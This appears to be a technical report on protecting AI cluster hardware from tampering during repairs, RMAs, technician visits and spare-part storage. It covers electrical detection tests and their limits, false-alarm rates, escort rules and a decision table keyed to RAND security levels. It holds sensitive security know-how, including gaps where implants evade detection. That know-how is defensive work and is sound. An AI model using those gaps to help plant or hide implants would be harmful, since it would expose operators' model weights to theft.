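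3. Software calculates how far each curve is from the same curve for a genuine board, and combines the results into one distance. The measure it uses, the Fréchet distance, is often explained as the shortest leash that lets a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other without either turning back.
4. If the distance is above a threshold, the board is suspect. One suggested threshold is the average distance between genuine boards plus three standard deviations.

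The probes cost about $20 each, but the analyzer is a laboratory instrument. The researchers tried the method on seven types of board.

| Board | Sample | What was different | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom test board | 4 boards with switchable implants | A small microcontroller or a 1-ohm resistor, among other additions | All | None |
| Arduino Due, a hobbyist board | 5 genuine, 5 altered | A transistor chip, a microcontroller and two logic chips | All | None |
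| PYNQ-Z1, a development board | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chips | All | None |
| PYNQ-Z2, a similar board | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chips | Errors with a single threshold | Errors with a single threshold |
| MSI H310M computer motherboard | 4 from one production line, 3 from another | One power transistor | All | None |
| Intel I350-T4 network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper parts on the same layout | All | None |
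| Arduino Uno, a hobbyist board | 13 official, 26 from two other vendors | Parts from other suppliers | All | None |

Of these, the network card is the most similar to a part in an AI cluster. The researchers could identify the counterfeit cards even when the cards were plugged into a motherboard and the probe was on the motherboard's slot.

The samples are too small to give reliable rates. Detecting five altered boards out of five is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 2 percent, the researchers would have needed to test 149 genuine boards without a false alarm. In most of the tests, they also asked whether any threshold could separate the two groups, which is easier than separating them with a threshold fixed in advance.

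In one test relevant to repair, they removed the main chip from all five PYNQ-Z1 boards and soldered the same chips back on. The measured distance changed by 2.7 to 11.4, far below 100, a suitable alarm threshold for that board. New solder alone is therefore unlikely to cause a false alarm with this method.

A replacement chip might raise a false alarm if it comes from a different batch than the original. Of three genuine PYNQ-Z2 boards, two had main chips from week 33 of 2020 and the third had one from week 21. The third board's measurements were further from those of the other two than one recycled-chip board's were from those of one genuine board in that pair. The motherboard result has the same drawback. All seven motherboards were genuine, and the researchers treated one production line as counterfeit for the experiment. If a depot fitted the other line's transistor during an honest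 repair, this test would raise a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues suggest measuring boards from every known batch and finding the closest match to the board being tested, which worked well on the Arduino Uno.

The most serious reason to doubt that the method would work on GPU hardware is the number of capacitors, the parts that smooth the supply voltage. In a simulation, the researchers hid a small chip among six capacitors. Single-point measurements taken elsewhere were at most 52.3 percent accurate, hardly better than guessing. Measuring between points on either side of the chip worked better, but accuracy fell to 59.3 percent when the points were as far apart as possible. Doubling the number of capacitors to 12 made the results worse, and a GPU module has far more than that.

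Another limit is that the experiment measured only one of the motherboard's more than 30 voltage domains. The method also can't detect an implant with its own battery, or a memory chip that someone removed, reprogrammed and put back. Reinstalling firmware deals with the reprogrammed chip.

*There's Waldo* (2025) uses similar measurements to help identify which component has changed, and its classifier was 96.7 percent accurate. This could be particularly useful after a repair. If the depot reports replacing one capacitor but the measurements indicate a change at the other end of the board, the report is incomplete or wrong.

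None of these experiments used a GPU server or a data center switch. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) cites the nearest example, an earlier demonstration in which researchers used radio waves inside a running rack-mounted server to detect tampering. This method detects changes inside a closed case after monitoring begins, so it might help protect a server in transit, but it can't show whether a board had already been altered. An operator should try any electrical test on its own hardware, including legitimately repaired boards, before using it to reject parts.

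### Repair documents that would help

Three documents would explain most legitimate differences. Operators should ask for them in the repair contract, because a workshop that hasn't kept these records can't easily recreate them later.

The first is the list of replaced components that staff already need when the part arrives. For each component, the list should give the position on the board, the maker, the part number, the date code and the reason for the replacement. The date code matters because two genuine chips with the same part number can give different measurements, as the PYNQ-Z2 result shows.

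After rework, the depot should photograph both sides of the board before putting the heat sink back, then send the pictures separately from the part. This lets the operator see areas it could not safely expose itself. If the visible parts of the board don't match the pictures on arrival, something changed after the depot took them.

The third is the set of board revision notices, which should come from the board's maker. They list what changed between revisions and which alternative parts the maker allows. A notice naming both MSI transistors would have quickly explained the difference between the production lines.

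A dishonest depot employee could list an implant as a replacement part or photograph a different board, so staff should check the depot's list against the maker's notices. A repair can explain a new capacitor where the design has one, but only the maker can confirm that a component belongs where the design has none.

### How many alarms would be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when tampering is very rare. Suppose that 1 returned part in 100,000 is altered, that a test detects 90 percent of altered parts, and that honest rework triggers it 2 percent of the time. All three values are assumptions. With 9,000 returns a year, the high estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the test raises about

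9,000 × 0.02 = 180

false alarms a year, or one every two days. The probability that any one alarm means tampering is

(0.00001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.00045

or about 0.05 percent. The operator would receive an altered part about once in 11 years and detect one about once in 12. By then, staff would have dealt with some 2,200 false alarms and would probably have stopped taking them seriously.

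Now suppose that repair records explain nine out of ten false alarms. Some real tampering will also look like a documented repair, so assume that the records wrongly explain one in ten of the altered parts that the test detects. A second test, with the same 90 percent and 2 percent rates, then checks the flagged parts that are still unexplained.

| Checks used | False alarms a year | Altered parts detected | Chance that an alarm means tampering |
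|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 180 | 90 percent | 0.05 percent |
| One test and repair records | 18 | 81 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Two independent tests | 3.6 | 81 percent | 2 percent |
| Two independent tests and repair records | 0.4 | 73 percent | 15 percent |

With all three checks, a false alarm occurs about once every three years, and an alarm has roughly a one in seven chance of being real, which is high enough to justify a laboratory examination. But the operator misses 27 percent of altered parts instead of 10 percent.

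The second test helps this much only if it is independent, meaning that a false alarm on the first test doesn't make one on the second more likely. Two electrical tests would not be independent, because both would react to a chip from a new batch. If the second test gave a false alarm on half of the 18 unexplained boards, nine a year would remain, and the chance that an alarm was real would be only 0.7 percent. An X-ray or a close look at the area concerned is a better follow-up to an electrical test.

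The assumed rate of tampering matters even more, and nobody knows the true rate. Investigating an alarm may not show whether a particular board was tampered with. Securing Hardware warns that an expert examining a board might notice something odd, but that the result won't be conclusive.

The tampering rate is presumably higher for some parts than for others. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 for units that spent weeks at a depot, identifiable as belonging to an operator that a foreign state is targeting. An alarm from a single test would then be correct about 4 percent of the time, and an alarm confirmed by all three checks would be correct about 95 percent of the time. The same inspection program is therefore much more informative when applied to a few dozen high-risk boards than when applied to every incoming part.

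## Technician visits and spare parts stored on site

Custody of a machine can break while it is still in its rack, because a service technician may open it there. TechRadar's *The CIA's most ridiculous Cold War spy weapon was a Xerox photocopier* retells the best-known story about this risk. In its version, the CIA asked Xerox in 1962 for a way to see what staff at the Soviet embassy in Washington copied on their Xerox 914. Xerox engineers mounted a home-movie camera inside a copier, pointed it at the machine's mirror and added a light sensor that triggered it with each copy. From 1963, the embassy's regular repairman installed the camera and collected the film during maintenance visits. The copier was large enough to hide the camera even with the maintenance panels off, and loud enough to mask its sound.

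Nearly all of this comes from one named witness, Ray Zoppoth, a retired Xerox engineer who helped design the camera and described it to Dawn Stover of Popular Science. Elliston (1999) reports in *The CIA's Xerox Spy-cam* that Stover confirmed the story with others who had worked on the project. TechRadar mentions only one such colleague, who refused to go on the record. The CIA has neither confirmed nor denied the story.

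The larger claims have even less support. *Spy in the copier gave CIA its coup* (Adams, 1996) reported that the camera caught nearly every document the Soviets copied for most of the decade, and that the CIA put cameras in other embassies' copiers too. According to Elliston's summary, Zoppoth only guessed at the wider use from the number of parts the CIA ordered. The Soviet bugs in the US embassy's typewriters are much better documented, in a history Maneki wrote for the NSA's history center (*Learning from the Enemy*, 2012).

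The copier story is plausible but not established, though the weakness it describes is real. In the story, the guards knew the repairman, and a camera in a tool bag didn't look out of place. To find the camera, the embassy would have needed someone who knew what the inside of a 914 should look like.

### Clearance and escorts

Three of the Australian Signals Directorate's controls, all updated in June 2026, cover work on site. Under ISM-0305, an appropriately cleared technician should do the work. If the technician isn't cleared, ISM-0307 requires staff to wipe the equipment first, and ISM-0306 requires an escort. The escort must be cleared and briefed, have the authority to direct the technician, know the equipment well enough to understand the work, and protect both the equipment and its data.

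The directorate prefers a cleared technician because that person will know how to protect the secrecy of any data the repair exposes. A clearance probably also makes sabotage less likely, but it doesn't show what the technician did, so a cleared technician's work needs the same inspection afterward (ISM-1598) as anyone else's.

New Zealand's GCSB gives escorts nearly the same duties, but says only that they *should* be familiar with the product, while the other duties are compulsory. For AI hardware, familiarity should be compulsory too. Suppose the job is to replace a power supply that slides out of the back of an eight-GPU server. An escort who knows the machine will stop a technician who starts pulling out the motherboard tray or plugs a laptop into the BMC's network port, whereas an escort from the security desk would see only a person with a valid badge working on the correct rack. The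 escort also needs the authority to halt the job on the spot, even if that leaves an expensive server idle.

GCSB also advises having enough escorts for the number of technicians. One escort can't watch two people if one is in front of the rack and the other is behind it.

Under NIST's control for uncleared maintenance staff, MA-5(1), operators can erase the machine's volatile memory and remove or physically disconnect its drives, which is more practical than wiping every drive before someone changes a fan. For a GPU server, that means moving the jobs elsewhere, cutting the power and locking the drives away until the technician has gone. Some parts can be swapped while the server is running, but the model would then still be in GPU memory.

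### Before, during and after a visit

A visit should start with a work order that someone other than the technician has approved. The order identifies the machine by serial number and rack position, and lists the part to replace and the panels to open. Staff confirm the technician's name with the vendor through the support portal, because badges are easy to fake. They then disconnect the machine from the cluster's network.

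The replacement part should be on site and checked before the engineer arrives. NVIDIA makes this easier by sending an engineer only once the customer has the part, but a four-hour contract leaves little time for the full set of receiving checks. If staff haven't finished them, the engineer can install the part and the whole server can stay in quarantine until they have.

The operator should supply the tools that visiting technicians use. NIST's control MA-3(1) requires organizations to inspect tools that maintenance staff bring in for improper modifications, and MA-3(2) requires them to check diagnostic media for malicious code before use. Inspecting a technician's laptop properly would take longer than most repairs, so it is easier to lend them one that the operator maintains. Staff can download the diagnostic software directly from the vendor and check its signature. NVIDIA includes onboard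 diagnostic tools in its standard support for DGX systems, so some troubleshooting may need no outside software.

The technician's own laptop, phone and USB sticks stay in a locker outside the hall. Vendors occasionally insist on using a special tool. Staff should connect it only to the machine under repair and keep any storage media it used, because the media may hold data from the server and a technician may later plug them in at another customer's site.

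During the work, the escort records the time, each panel opened, each connector touched, and the serial number of every part installed or removed. If the case is open, the escort also photographs the inner boards for the baseline. At the end, the escort counts the tools. The failed part goes into a numbered bag, never the technician's own bag.

How much to check afterward depends on what the technician could reach.

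| Work done | What the technician could reach | Checks before the machine rejoins the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cable or transceiver swapped | Ports on this machine and its neighbors | Photograph of the ports, transceiver's electronic serial number, cable map, link test |
| Power supply or fan swapped with the case closed | The slot and any exposed ports | The checks above, the BMC's event log, new attestation reports |
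| Case opened or tray removed | Every board inside | All of the above, component list, comparison of photographs, firmware reinstallation |
| Remote session with administrator rights | Firmware and settings, but not hardware | List of accounts and settings, new attestation reports, firmware reinstallation |

Many servers have a switch that logs when someone removes the cover. A logged removal during a job that didn't require opening the server is an easily checked and fairly reliable warning, as long as staff copy the log off the machine before an altered BMC can edit it.

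Machines near the one being serviced also need checking. GCSB treats equipment under repair as being as sensitive as the room it will return to, and the same rule makes sense for visits. A technician fixing an unimportant management server may be standing a meter from machines that hold model weights, so the level of escort should match the most sensitive machine within reach. GCSB also advises a technical inspection of everything that returns to a secure area after repair, even minor items.

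Staff can request new attestation reports from neighboring equipment and compare its ports with a photograph from before the visit. Network logs also give a rough indication of what a technician touched. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a Microsoft Research paper on data center robots, note that technicians who move fiber cables to reach one part can cause brief packet loss in the others they touch. A burst of errors on a neighboring link is nearly always innocent, but it suggests that someone touched the cable.

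### Remote vendor sessions

A vendor's engineer can also work on a machine from another country. According to *Enterprise Support Services*, NVIDIA offers remote troubleshooting and sells the services of a site reliability engineer who remotely trains customers' staff to manage a cluster. A remote engineer can't add components to a board, but one with administrator rights on a BMC could quickly change firmware on many machines.

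NIST's control MA-4 requires organizations to approve and monitor remote maintenance, use strong authentication, keep records, and end both the session and its network connection when the work is done. A stricter addition, MA-4(3), requires the vendor's computer to be as secure as the system it connects to. Otherwise, staff must separate the faulty component from the system before the work starts, then inspect and clean it before reconnecting it.

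In a cluster, staff can meet these requirements by opening a connection to one isolated machine through a gateway that records the session, using an account that expires the same day. The gateway should have no route to other machines' BMCs. Sharing a screen is often simpler, with the vendor's engineer giving instructions and the operator's engineer typing. This is slower, but the operator's engineer can refuse to run a command.

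Diagnostic bundles sent to the vendor during a session can contain network addresses, account names and sometimes passwords, so someone should read them first.

### Contractors with thousands of machines

Escorting every visitor is feasible even in a large cluster. At the rates estimated earlier for 100,000 GPUs, about eight servers and two network links would need repair each day. If each job takes two hours including paperwork, escorting would take 20 hours a day, or 140 hours a week, which four people could cover.

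The actual workload is larger because repairs often take several attempts. According to Hong and colleagues, the first ticket for a failed link is usually for a technician to unplug the transceiver and plug it back in. If the fault returns, the next ticket is for cleaning the transceiver and the fiber. After that, technicians replace the transceivers, then the cable, and finally the network card, line card or switch. One bad link can require four or more visits to the same rack.

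Much of this work may fall to contractors who spend all day in the halls, which makes it impractical to escort them like visitors. It is better to clear them as the operator would its own staff and to build the controls into the tools they already use. A contractor under pressure to close tickets will skip any form that takes longer than the repair, but recording the old and new serial numbers adds almost no time if scanning them is what closes the ticket. Racks can be set to unlock only when they have an open ticket, and a computer can assign the tickets so that nobody chooses which machine to open.

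Even so, a dishonest contractor with a genuine ticket has several unsupervised minutes with a server. Operators could require an escort or a second contractor only for jobs that involve opening a case, and use cameras to monitor cable work. They should also compare the machines' logs with the tickets each day, because it is easier to find out why a cover was opened without a ticket the next morning than six months later.

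Buying more vendor labor brings more outsiders into the building. Under NVIDIA's top DGX support option, Business Critical Plus, technicians come to replace even parts that customers could swap themselves. An operator worried about tampering would do better to train its own staff to replace those parts.

### Repair robots

Several large operators are trying robots for this work. Meta has tested two dual-armed robots on network cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting. Meta is also testing a robotic arm that turns servers off and on, and machines at its Prometheus site in Ohio that reseat components. The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems.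 Google has shown footage of robots at work in its facility and named repair as one possible use, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*.

Microsoft's prototypes do narrower jobs. One grips a transceiver among crowded cables and reseats it. Another takes a few minutes to separate a transceiver from its fiber, inspect and clean both, and reconnect them. If it can't get them clean, it flags the job for a person. Hong and colleagues rate this work between levels 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 4 means no one would need to enter the halls.

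A robot that only reseats transceivers removes some reasons for a person to be near the rack. It can also photograph every port it visits, which would keep that part of the baseline current without extra work. But the robot warrants the same suspicion as the technician it replaces. At level 2 a person may steer it from a distance, which makes the job a remote session in which an outsider can also move equipment. In Microsoft's design, other software schedules and controls the robots, so someone who broke into that software could unplug cables across a hall. Robots may eventually carry spare transceivers and fit them unaided, in which case the parts they carry are also part of the site's spare stock.

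For now, people do the repairs that matter most here, such as those that involve opening a GPU server. Operators that use robots also get visits from the technicians who service the robots.

### Keeping altered parts off the shelf

An attacker who alters a spare part doesn't need to know when a server will fail. The part can sit on the shelf for months before someone installs it during an ordinary repair. By then, the camera footage from the day it was altered may be gone. If a batch of spares came from one compromised source, each repair that uses one puts another altered part into the cluster.

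Operators should run the full receiving checks when a part enters the spares pool, while no server is waiting for it. After that, they only need to show that nobody has touched it. Staff put the part in a sealed bag, record the seal number and the part's signed measurements in the inventory, and lock the bag in a cage that takes two people to open. Someone without a key to the cage should count the stock.

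Parts just removed from a machine are the most likely to contaminate the stock of clean spares. For example, a technician may swap a network card, find that the fault persists and the old card is fine, and naturally drop it back into the spares bin, even though it may have spent an hour on a trolley or a night in a van. Every part removed from a machine, including those that staff salvage from dead servers, should go into a separate, locked stock for untested returns and move to the clean stock only after it passes the same checks as a delivery.

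Checking new spare parts delays their use, so the operator needs to keep more of them in stock. Suppose a cluster uses 10 power supplies a week on average, failures are independent, and a replacement takes a week to arrive. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, 18 spares cover that week with 99 percent probability. If each new power supply also spends two weeks in quarantine, the stock has to cover three weeks, and the number rises to 43. If the part is expensive, the 25 extra units give the operator a good reason to make the checks faster.

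Spare servers are easier to monitor than spare parts. A spare server kept powered on in a rack can go through the same attestation every day as the working machines, which isn't possible for a card stored in a bag.

### Choosing a spare and checking it again

After a repair ticket is opened, software should pick any spare part it needs at random from the clean stock and send the storeroom the serial number to issue. Otherwise, a technician who has altered a card could choose which server receives it. Issuing the oldest part first, as storerooms commonly do, makes the next part predictable.

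Choosing spares at random stops an attacker from picking which server gets an altered part, but it doesn't reduce the number of altered parts that enter service, because the cluster will eventually use up the stock. If 2 percent of the servers hold something the attacker wants, one altered spare has a 2 percent chance of reaching one of them, and with ten altered spares the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. In a cluster where every server works on the same valuable model, nearly any server will do, so random choice protects very little. It also does little when the stock is small. If the attacker has altered one of three spares, there is a one in three chance that the technician picks it.

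The check at installation matters more. Staff compare the seal with the inventory, install the part while the server is still off the cluster's network, and request a signed report of the part's firmware measurements. The result is unusually easy to interpret because nobody should have powered the part since it entered the pool, so the measurements should be identical to those in the inventory. If they differ, even because the part has a newer approved version, someone has opened the bag or the record is wrong. Staff should update the firmware, which may be months out of date, only after this comparison.

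The security of parts that can't produce a signed report depends on the seal, the cage and the electronic serial number, all of which an insider could defeat. Auditing a sample helps somewhat. If 5 of 200 sealed spares have alterations that an inspector would recognize, examining 20 at random gives a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. Spreading orders over several purchases and more than one distributor also makes it less likely that all the spares come from a single bad source.

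### Owning spares or relying on the vendor's

NVIDIA's *Onsite Spares Service Program* describes a program that lets DGX customers buy spare parts, "as available", from NVIDIA's distributors and authorized partners. Customers manage the spares themselves. For the older DGX-1, each seller could decide whether to offer spares. Spares for the DGX A100 came with RMA service, so customers could return a failed spare for exchange. According to NVIDIA, any spare that shipped in the last 90 days of a customer's support period had a 90-day warranty.

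The alternative is to rely on the stock in NVIDIA's service centers. Some data center equipment suppliers also keep their own stock in a customer's building, and the table includes that arrangement for comparison.

| | Operator's own stock on site | Vendor's stock in a regional center | Vendor's stock in the operator's building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The operator buys parts in advance and pays for storage and staff | Part of the support contract, with four-hour delivery as a paid option | Depends on the contract |
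| Speed | Minutes to hours | Four hours or the next business day, once the vendor approves the RMA | Minutes to hours |
| Who could alter a part | The seller and carrier before delivery, then the operator's own insiders | The vendor's staff and carriers, who know the destination once an order exists | The vendor's staff and the operator's insiders, possibly for months |
| Time for checks before use | Weeks or months | Hours | Weeks or months, if the contract lets the operator open the bags |

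Four-hour delivery is available only in selected countries and requires a minimum purchase. The vendor must also approve the RMA before a daily cutoff time. An operator with its own spare can replace the part before settling any dispute about the fault.

The main security benefit of keeping spares on site is that the operator has time to check them before they are needed. If a part is ordered only after a server breaks, a check that takes a day keeps the server idle for that day, so there is pressure to skip it. The main drawback is that the storeroom becomes a target for attackers. An operator that keeps its spares in a locked cage and maintains a reliable inventory is probably better off with its own stock, but one that keeps them on an open shelf would be safer with next-day delivery.

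Ownership doesn't keep the pool separate from the vendor's refurbished stock for long. Suppose an operator starts with 100 new spares, issues them at random, and refills the pool with whatever NVIDIA sends in exchange for each failed part. After 100 exchanges, the share of the original spares still on the shelf is about

(1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so nearly two-thirds of the pool now consists of exchange units, new or refurbished. To avoid this, the operator could buy new spares for its most sensitive servers and use exchange units elsewhere. It can't simply shop around for parts, because NVIDIA tells owners of the DGX H100 and H200 to use only replacements that it supplies. An operator should get written confirmation that a distributor's spare counts as one.

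The program also doesn't solve the problem for GPUs. The DGX A100's spares list included no GPUs, so an operator that wants spare GPUs of its own may have to keep complete servers. Its staff can take a GPU module from one only if the support terms allow them to open the case.

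## Deciding whether to accept, restrict or scrap a returned part

After the checks, someone has to decide whether a returned part can be used again, and where. Clean results aren't enough to decide this, because some alterations could pass every check described so far. The decision also depends on the route the part took, how much of the cluster it could reach, and how capable an attacker the operator means to resist. Operators should write a rule based on these factors in advance, because once a server is idle, nearly everyone involved wants it back, and the person who has to refuse needs a rule to cite.

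### What security standards cover

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, defines the five security levels usually used to rank attackers. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, SL4 adds the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies, and SL5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* compares such a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

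One attack in RAND's catalog, the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, resembles a repair visit. According to a Yahoo News report that RAND cites, the attackers set up front companies and broke into five vendors to get one mechanic inside with a USB device.

The SL5 standard has no control on repair or RMAs, and it includes nothing from NIST's family of maintenance controls. Its closest control is SR-10, on inspecting equipment for tampering. NIST's notes apply SR-10 to parts that have left the organization's premises, but neither the standard nor the notes cover what to do with a part that an inspection can't clear. The gap may exist because version 0.1 covers only measures that operators must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chip designs, and later versions will build on government frameworks that do have maintenance controls.

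NIST's draft guidance also doesn't cover repair. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. They discuss how to keep jobs running through these failures but not how to return the failed hardware to service, and they leave supply-chain security to a separate project. They also acknowledge that established standards specifically for AI data centers are lacking.

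NIST's (2026) agenda for a July 2026 workshop lists talks on two forthcoming documents, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Until such documents cover repair, operators have to write their own rule for returned parts, and the table below is one proposal.

### Sorting routes, parts and checks

Repairs fall into three groups for this decision. In the first, the operator keeps custody throughout, because it uses a sealed spare from its own cage or its own staff do the repair. In the second, an exchange unit or a technician's visit breaks custody, but the break is short or hard for an attacker to use against a particular operator. In the third, the same unit goes to a depot for repair or back to the integrator, which gives outsiders weeks with a machine whose owner they know.

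A part's *reach* is what it could access if someone had altered it. Fans, power supplies, cables and optical modules have narrow reach. GPU modules, motherboards, network cards, drives, compute trays and switches have wide reach because they can read a server's memory or traffic, or control other parts. Reach also depends on where the part is installed. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between servers and never crosses the outer firewall, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, so one altered network card may be able to contact thousands of machines. The same card in an isolated test server has narrow reach.

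The table uses three levels of checking:

- Light checks compare the shipment, seals and serial numbers with the records, and collect a signed report from any part that can produce one.
- Standard checks add the component list, a firmware reinstallation, a second set of signed reports, and a camera comparison of the visible parts of the board.
- Full checks add a close inspection with the heat sinks off, direct programming of the BMC if there is one, an X-ray or electrical test, and several days of monitored running.

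### The decision table

Each entry gives the minimum checks and the outcome if the part passes them.

| Custody break | Reach | Attackers up to SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (own sealed spare, or repair by own staff) | Narrow | Light, full service | Light, full service | Light, full service |
| None | Wide | Light, full service | Light, full service | Standard, full service |
| Short or hard to aim (exchange unit, technician's visit) | Narrow | Light, full service | Light, full service | Standard, full service |
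| Short or hard to aim | Wide | Standard, full service | Standard, full service | Full, restricted service |
| Long, owner known (depot repair, return to integrator) | Narrow | Light, full service | Standard, full service | Scrap |
| Long, owner known | Wide | Standard, full service | Full, restricted service | Scrap |

If a check turns up something that nobody can explain, the outcome in every row is further examination.

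The columns differ mainly in how far a signed report can be trusted. RAND considers the physical protection of a security chip hard to break and thinks that probably only large organizations develop the skill, but it believes capable states could do it. A valid report from a GPU is therefore good evidence that a criminal hasn't tampered with it, but weaker evidence that an agency hasn't, if the agency had the GPU for three weeks.

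Current hardware doesn't close that gap. The SL5 standard calls for accelerators that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response. Staff could then replace part of the physical inspection with an electronic check. The standard also notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on the CPU.

An operator should never reach the two "scrap" entries, because it has no reason to pay to repair a part it would refuse on return. It should keep the failed part and install a spare instead. At SL5, spares for the most sensitive machines would have to come from new stock that the operator bought in bulk and inspected well before needing it. This stock still carries some risk because a bulk order also has the operator's name on it, but staff can take a few units apart and have months to examine the others.

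Missing records should count against a part. If a depot can't list what it replaced, or a carrier can't account for a two-day stop, staff should use the next column to the right. If the operator is already using the SL5 column, the part shouldn't return to service.

The operator can apply different columns to different halls. A company may need to resist a foreign state in the hall where it trains its newest model, but only criminals in the hall where it runs models anyone can download. It can then use a returned server that it would refuse in the first hall for a full working life in the second, which is usually better than scrapping it.

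### Further examination

A part under further examination stays in quarantine while staff look for the cause. The search needs a deadline, such as two weeks. If the depot or the maker explains the difference, staff record the explanation and consult the table again. If staff find firmware that the vendor never signed, or a component that the maker can't account for, the part becomes evidence and must not return to service. Staff should also recall every other part that came through the same workshop.

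Many cases will reach the deadline without an answer. The operator can then return a narrow-reach part to the vendor for exchange, but should scrap a wide-reach one. A thorough laboratory search can cost far more than a $35,000 GPU module, so it is worth paying for only to learn about the other parts from the same source, which could number in the hundreds.

### Restricted service

Restricted service lets the operator use a part that it can't fully trust. Staff remove the things that an attacker would want from the part's surroundings:

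- The machine runs work that would do little harm if it leaked or went wrong, such as tests on public models and data. It can't join a sensitive training job, because each server in such a job holds part of the model.
- It connects through its own switches, and its BMC has a separate management network. It stores no passwords that work elsewhere.
- Staff record every outgoing connection and repeat the signed measurements daily and after each restart.
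- The restriction has an end date, when someone has to make a new decision.

The SL5 standard keeps the most sensitive models in *Weight Enclaves*, isolated sections where only approved and signed code may run. Experiments and lower-risk models run elsewhere on the protected network, and a returned GPU could serve there. The GPU would still be inside a guarded building with other valuable research, so a cautious operator might prefer a different site.

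The enclaves also have a physical cap on how fast data can leave, which limits the damage from an implant that every check missed. The standard leaves the figure open. Suppose that a model takes up 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 megabit per second. Copying the whole model out would then take

(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 185 days, even if the implant used the entire link. The cap does nothing against sabotage, or against an implant with its own radio. For the second problem, the standard requires shielded racks and bans wireless devices.

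At IBM's crash rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends out about eight servers a day. If each spends 90 days in restricted service after it returns, about 720 servers are restricted at any time, nearly 6 percent of the cluster. An operator without enough unimportant work for them has to shorten the restricted period, repair more servers on site, or scrap more of them.

### Why a quiet probation proves little

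It is tempting to treat the restricted period as a test and promote any machine that behaves well. But an implant may be dormant, and the beacon in the leaked NSA article first made contact several months after delivery. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of these machines has an implant, that each implant becomes active at a random time over two years, and that staff notice 90 percent of those that do. The chance that a given implant reveals itself within three months is

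(3 ÷ 24) × 0.9 ≈ 0.11

After three months with no sign of an implant, the chance that a machine has one falls only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,127. Even these assumptions are generous, since an implant triggered by a particular network or workload would never become active in restricted service, because the restrictions remove its trigger.

Waiting is still useful because a vendor may revoke a certificate or publish a firmware flaw in the meantime, or another customer may find an altered part from the same depot. At the end of the term, staff can check for such news and repeat the standard checks. An SL4 operator can reasonably return the machine to full service on that basis, as long as nobody treats an uneventful term as evidence that the part is safe. At SL5, restricted service should last for the rest of the part's life.

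### Sharing machine time with performance tests

A repaired machine needs performance tests anyway. In the test suite described in SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security*, an industry newsletter article on companies that rent out GPUs, performance tests take a few hours and reliability tests take a few days. Staff can do much of the security work during these tests.

| Hours | Performance work | Security work |
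|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | None | Match the records, take photographs, collect signed reports, reinstall firmware, disconnect the power |
| 4–12 | Speed tests of the GPUs, memory and links | Fresh signed reports and component list, then a record of network traffic |
| 12–68 | Reliability test under heavy load | Continued record of network traffic, alerts for any unexpected connection |
| 68–72 | Review of errors | Restart, repeat of the signed reports, comparison with the earlier ones |

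In this plan the security work adds about four hours to a test that takes nearly three days. The firmware reinstallation has to come before the performance tests, because new firmware can change a machine's speed and staff would have to repeat any earlier results. An inspection with the heat sinks off also has to come before the tests, since a technician may damage something or refit a heat sink badly.

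The suite needs at least four servers because it also tests how servers work together. Staff should therefore test returned servers with one another or with servers that never leave quarantine. Three servers borrowed from production would spend days connected to one that nobody had cleared.

Post-repair tests should check the accuracy of a part's results as well as its speed. Guo and Tomlinson warn of *silent data corruption*, in which a chip gives wrong results without reporting an error, and note that many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests. A repaired GPU could run at full speed and still damage a model. Comparing its results with those of a trusted GPU would catch frequent errors, whether a defect or tampering caused them.

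As with acceptance tests, a part that does well on a speed test may still have been tampered with, and a GPU with perfect signed reports can have a cracked solder joint. A pass in one kind of test therefore doesn't count toward the other. The operator should record the two results separately and make a different person responsible for each, so that a good speed test doesn't become a reason to skip the signed reports.

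### One year in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs

The high estimate for such a cluster was about 25 GPU exchanges a day, or 9,125 a year. If each incoming module spends three days in quarantine, the average number held there is

25 × 3 = 75

The operator has to buy about $2.6 million worth of extra modules at $35,000 each, plus about 20 more to cover busy periods. Even so, fewer than one GPU in 1,000 is waiting at any time.

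Quarantine ties up more hardware when whole servers come back. If eight servers come back each day and each is held for three days, 24 servers, or 192 GPUs, are in quarantine at a time. That is only 2 percent of the spare machines the cluster would have with IBM's 10 percent buffer.

The next table adds labor. The hours per module are assumptions, because no operator appears to have published its own figures. Two other assumptions are that a technician works 1,700 hours a year and costs $100 an hour.

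| Checks | Hours per module | Hours a year | Full-time staff | Labor cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5 | 4,563 | 3 | $0.5 million |
| Standard | 2 | 18,250 | 11 | $1.8 million |
| Full | 12 | 109,500 | 64 | $11 million |
| Full for one module in ten, standard for the rest | 3 on average | 27,375 | 16 | $2.7 million |

Full checks on every module would require 64 people, and most of the alarms would be false. The mixed policy in the last row requires 16 people. Under that policy, a tenth of the modules get full checks, and those modules take up 40 percent of the hours.

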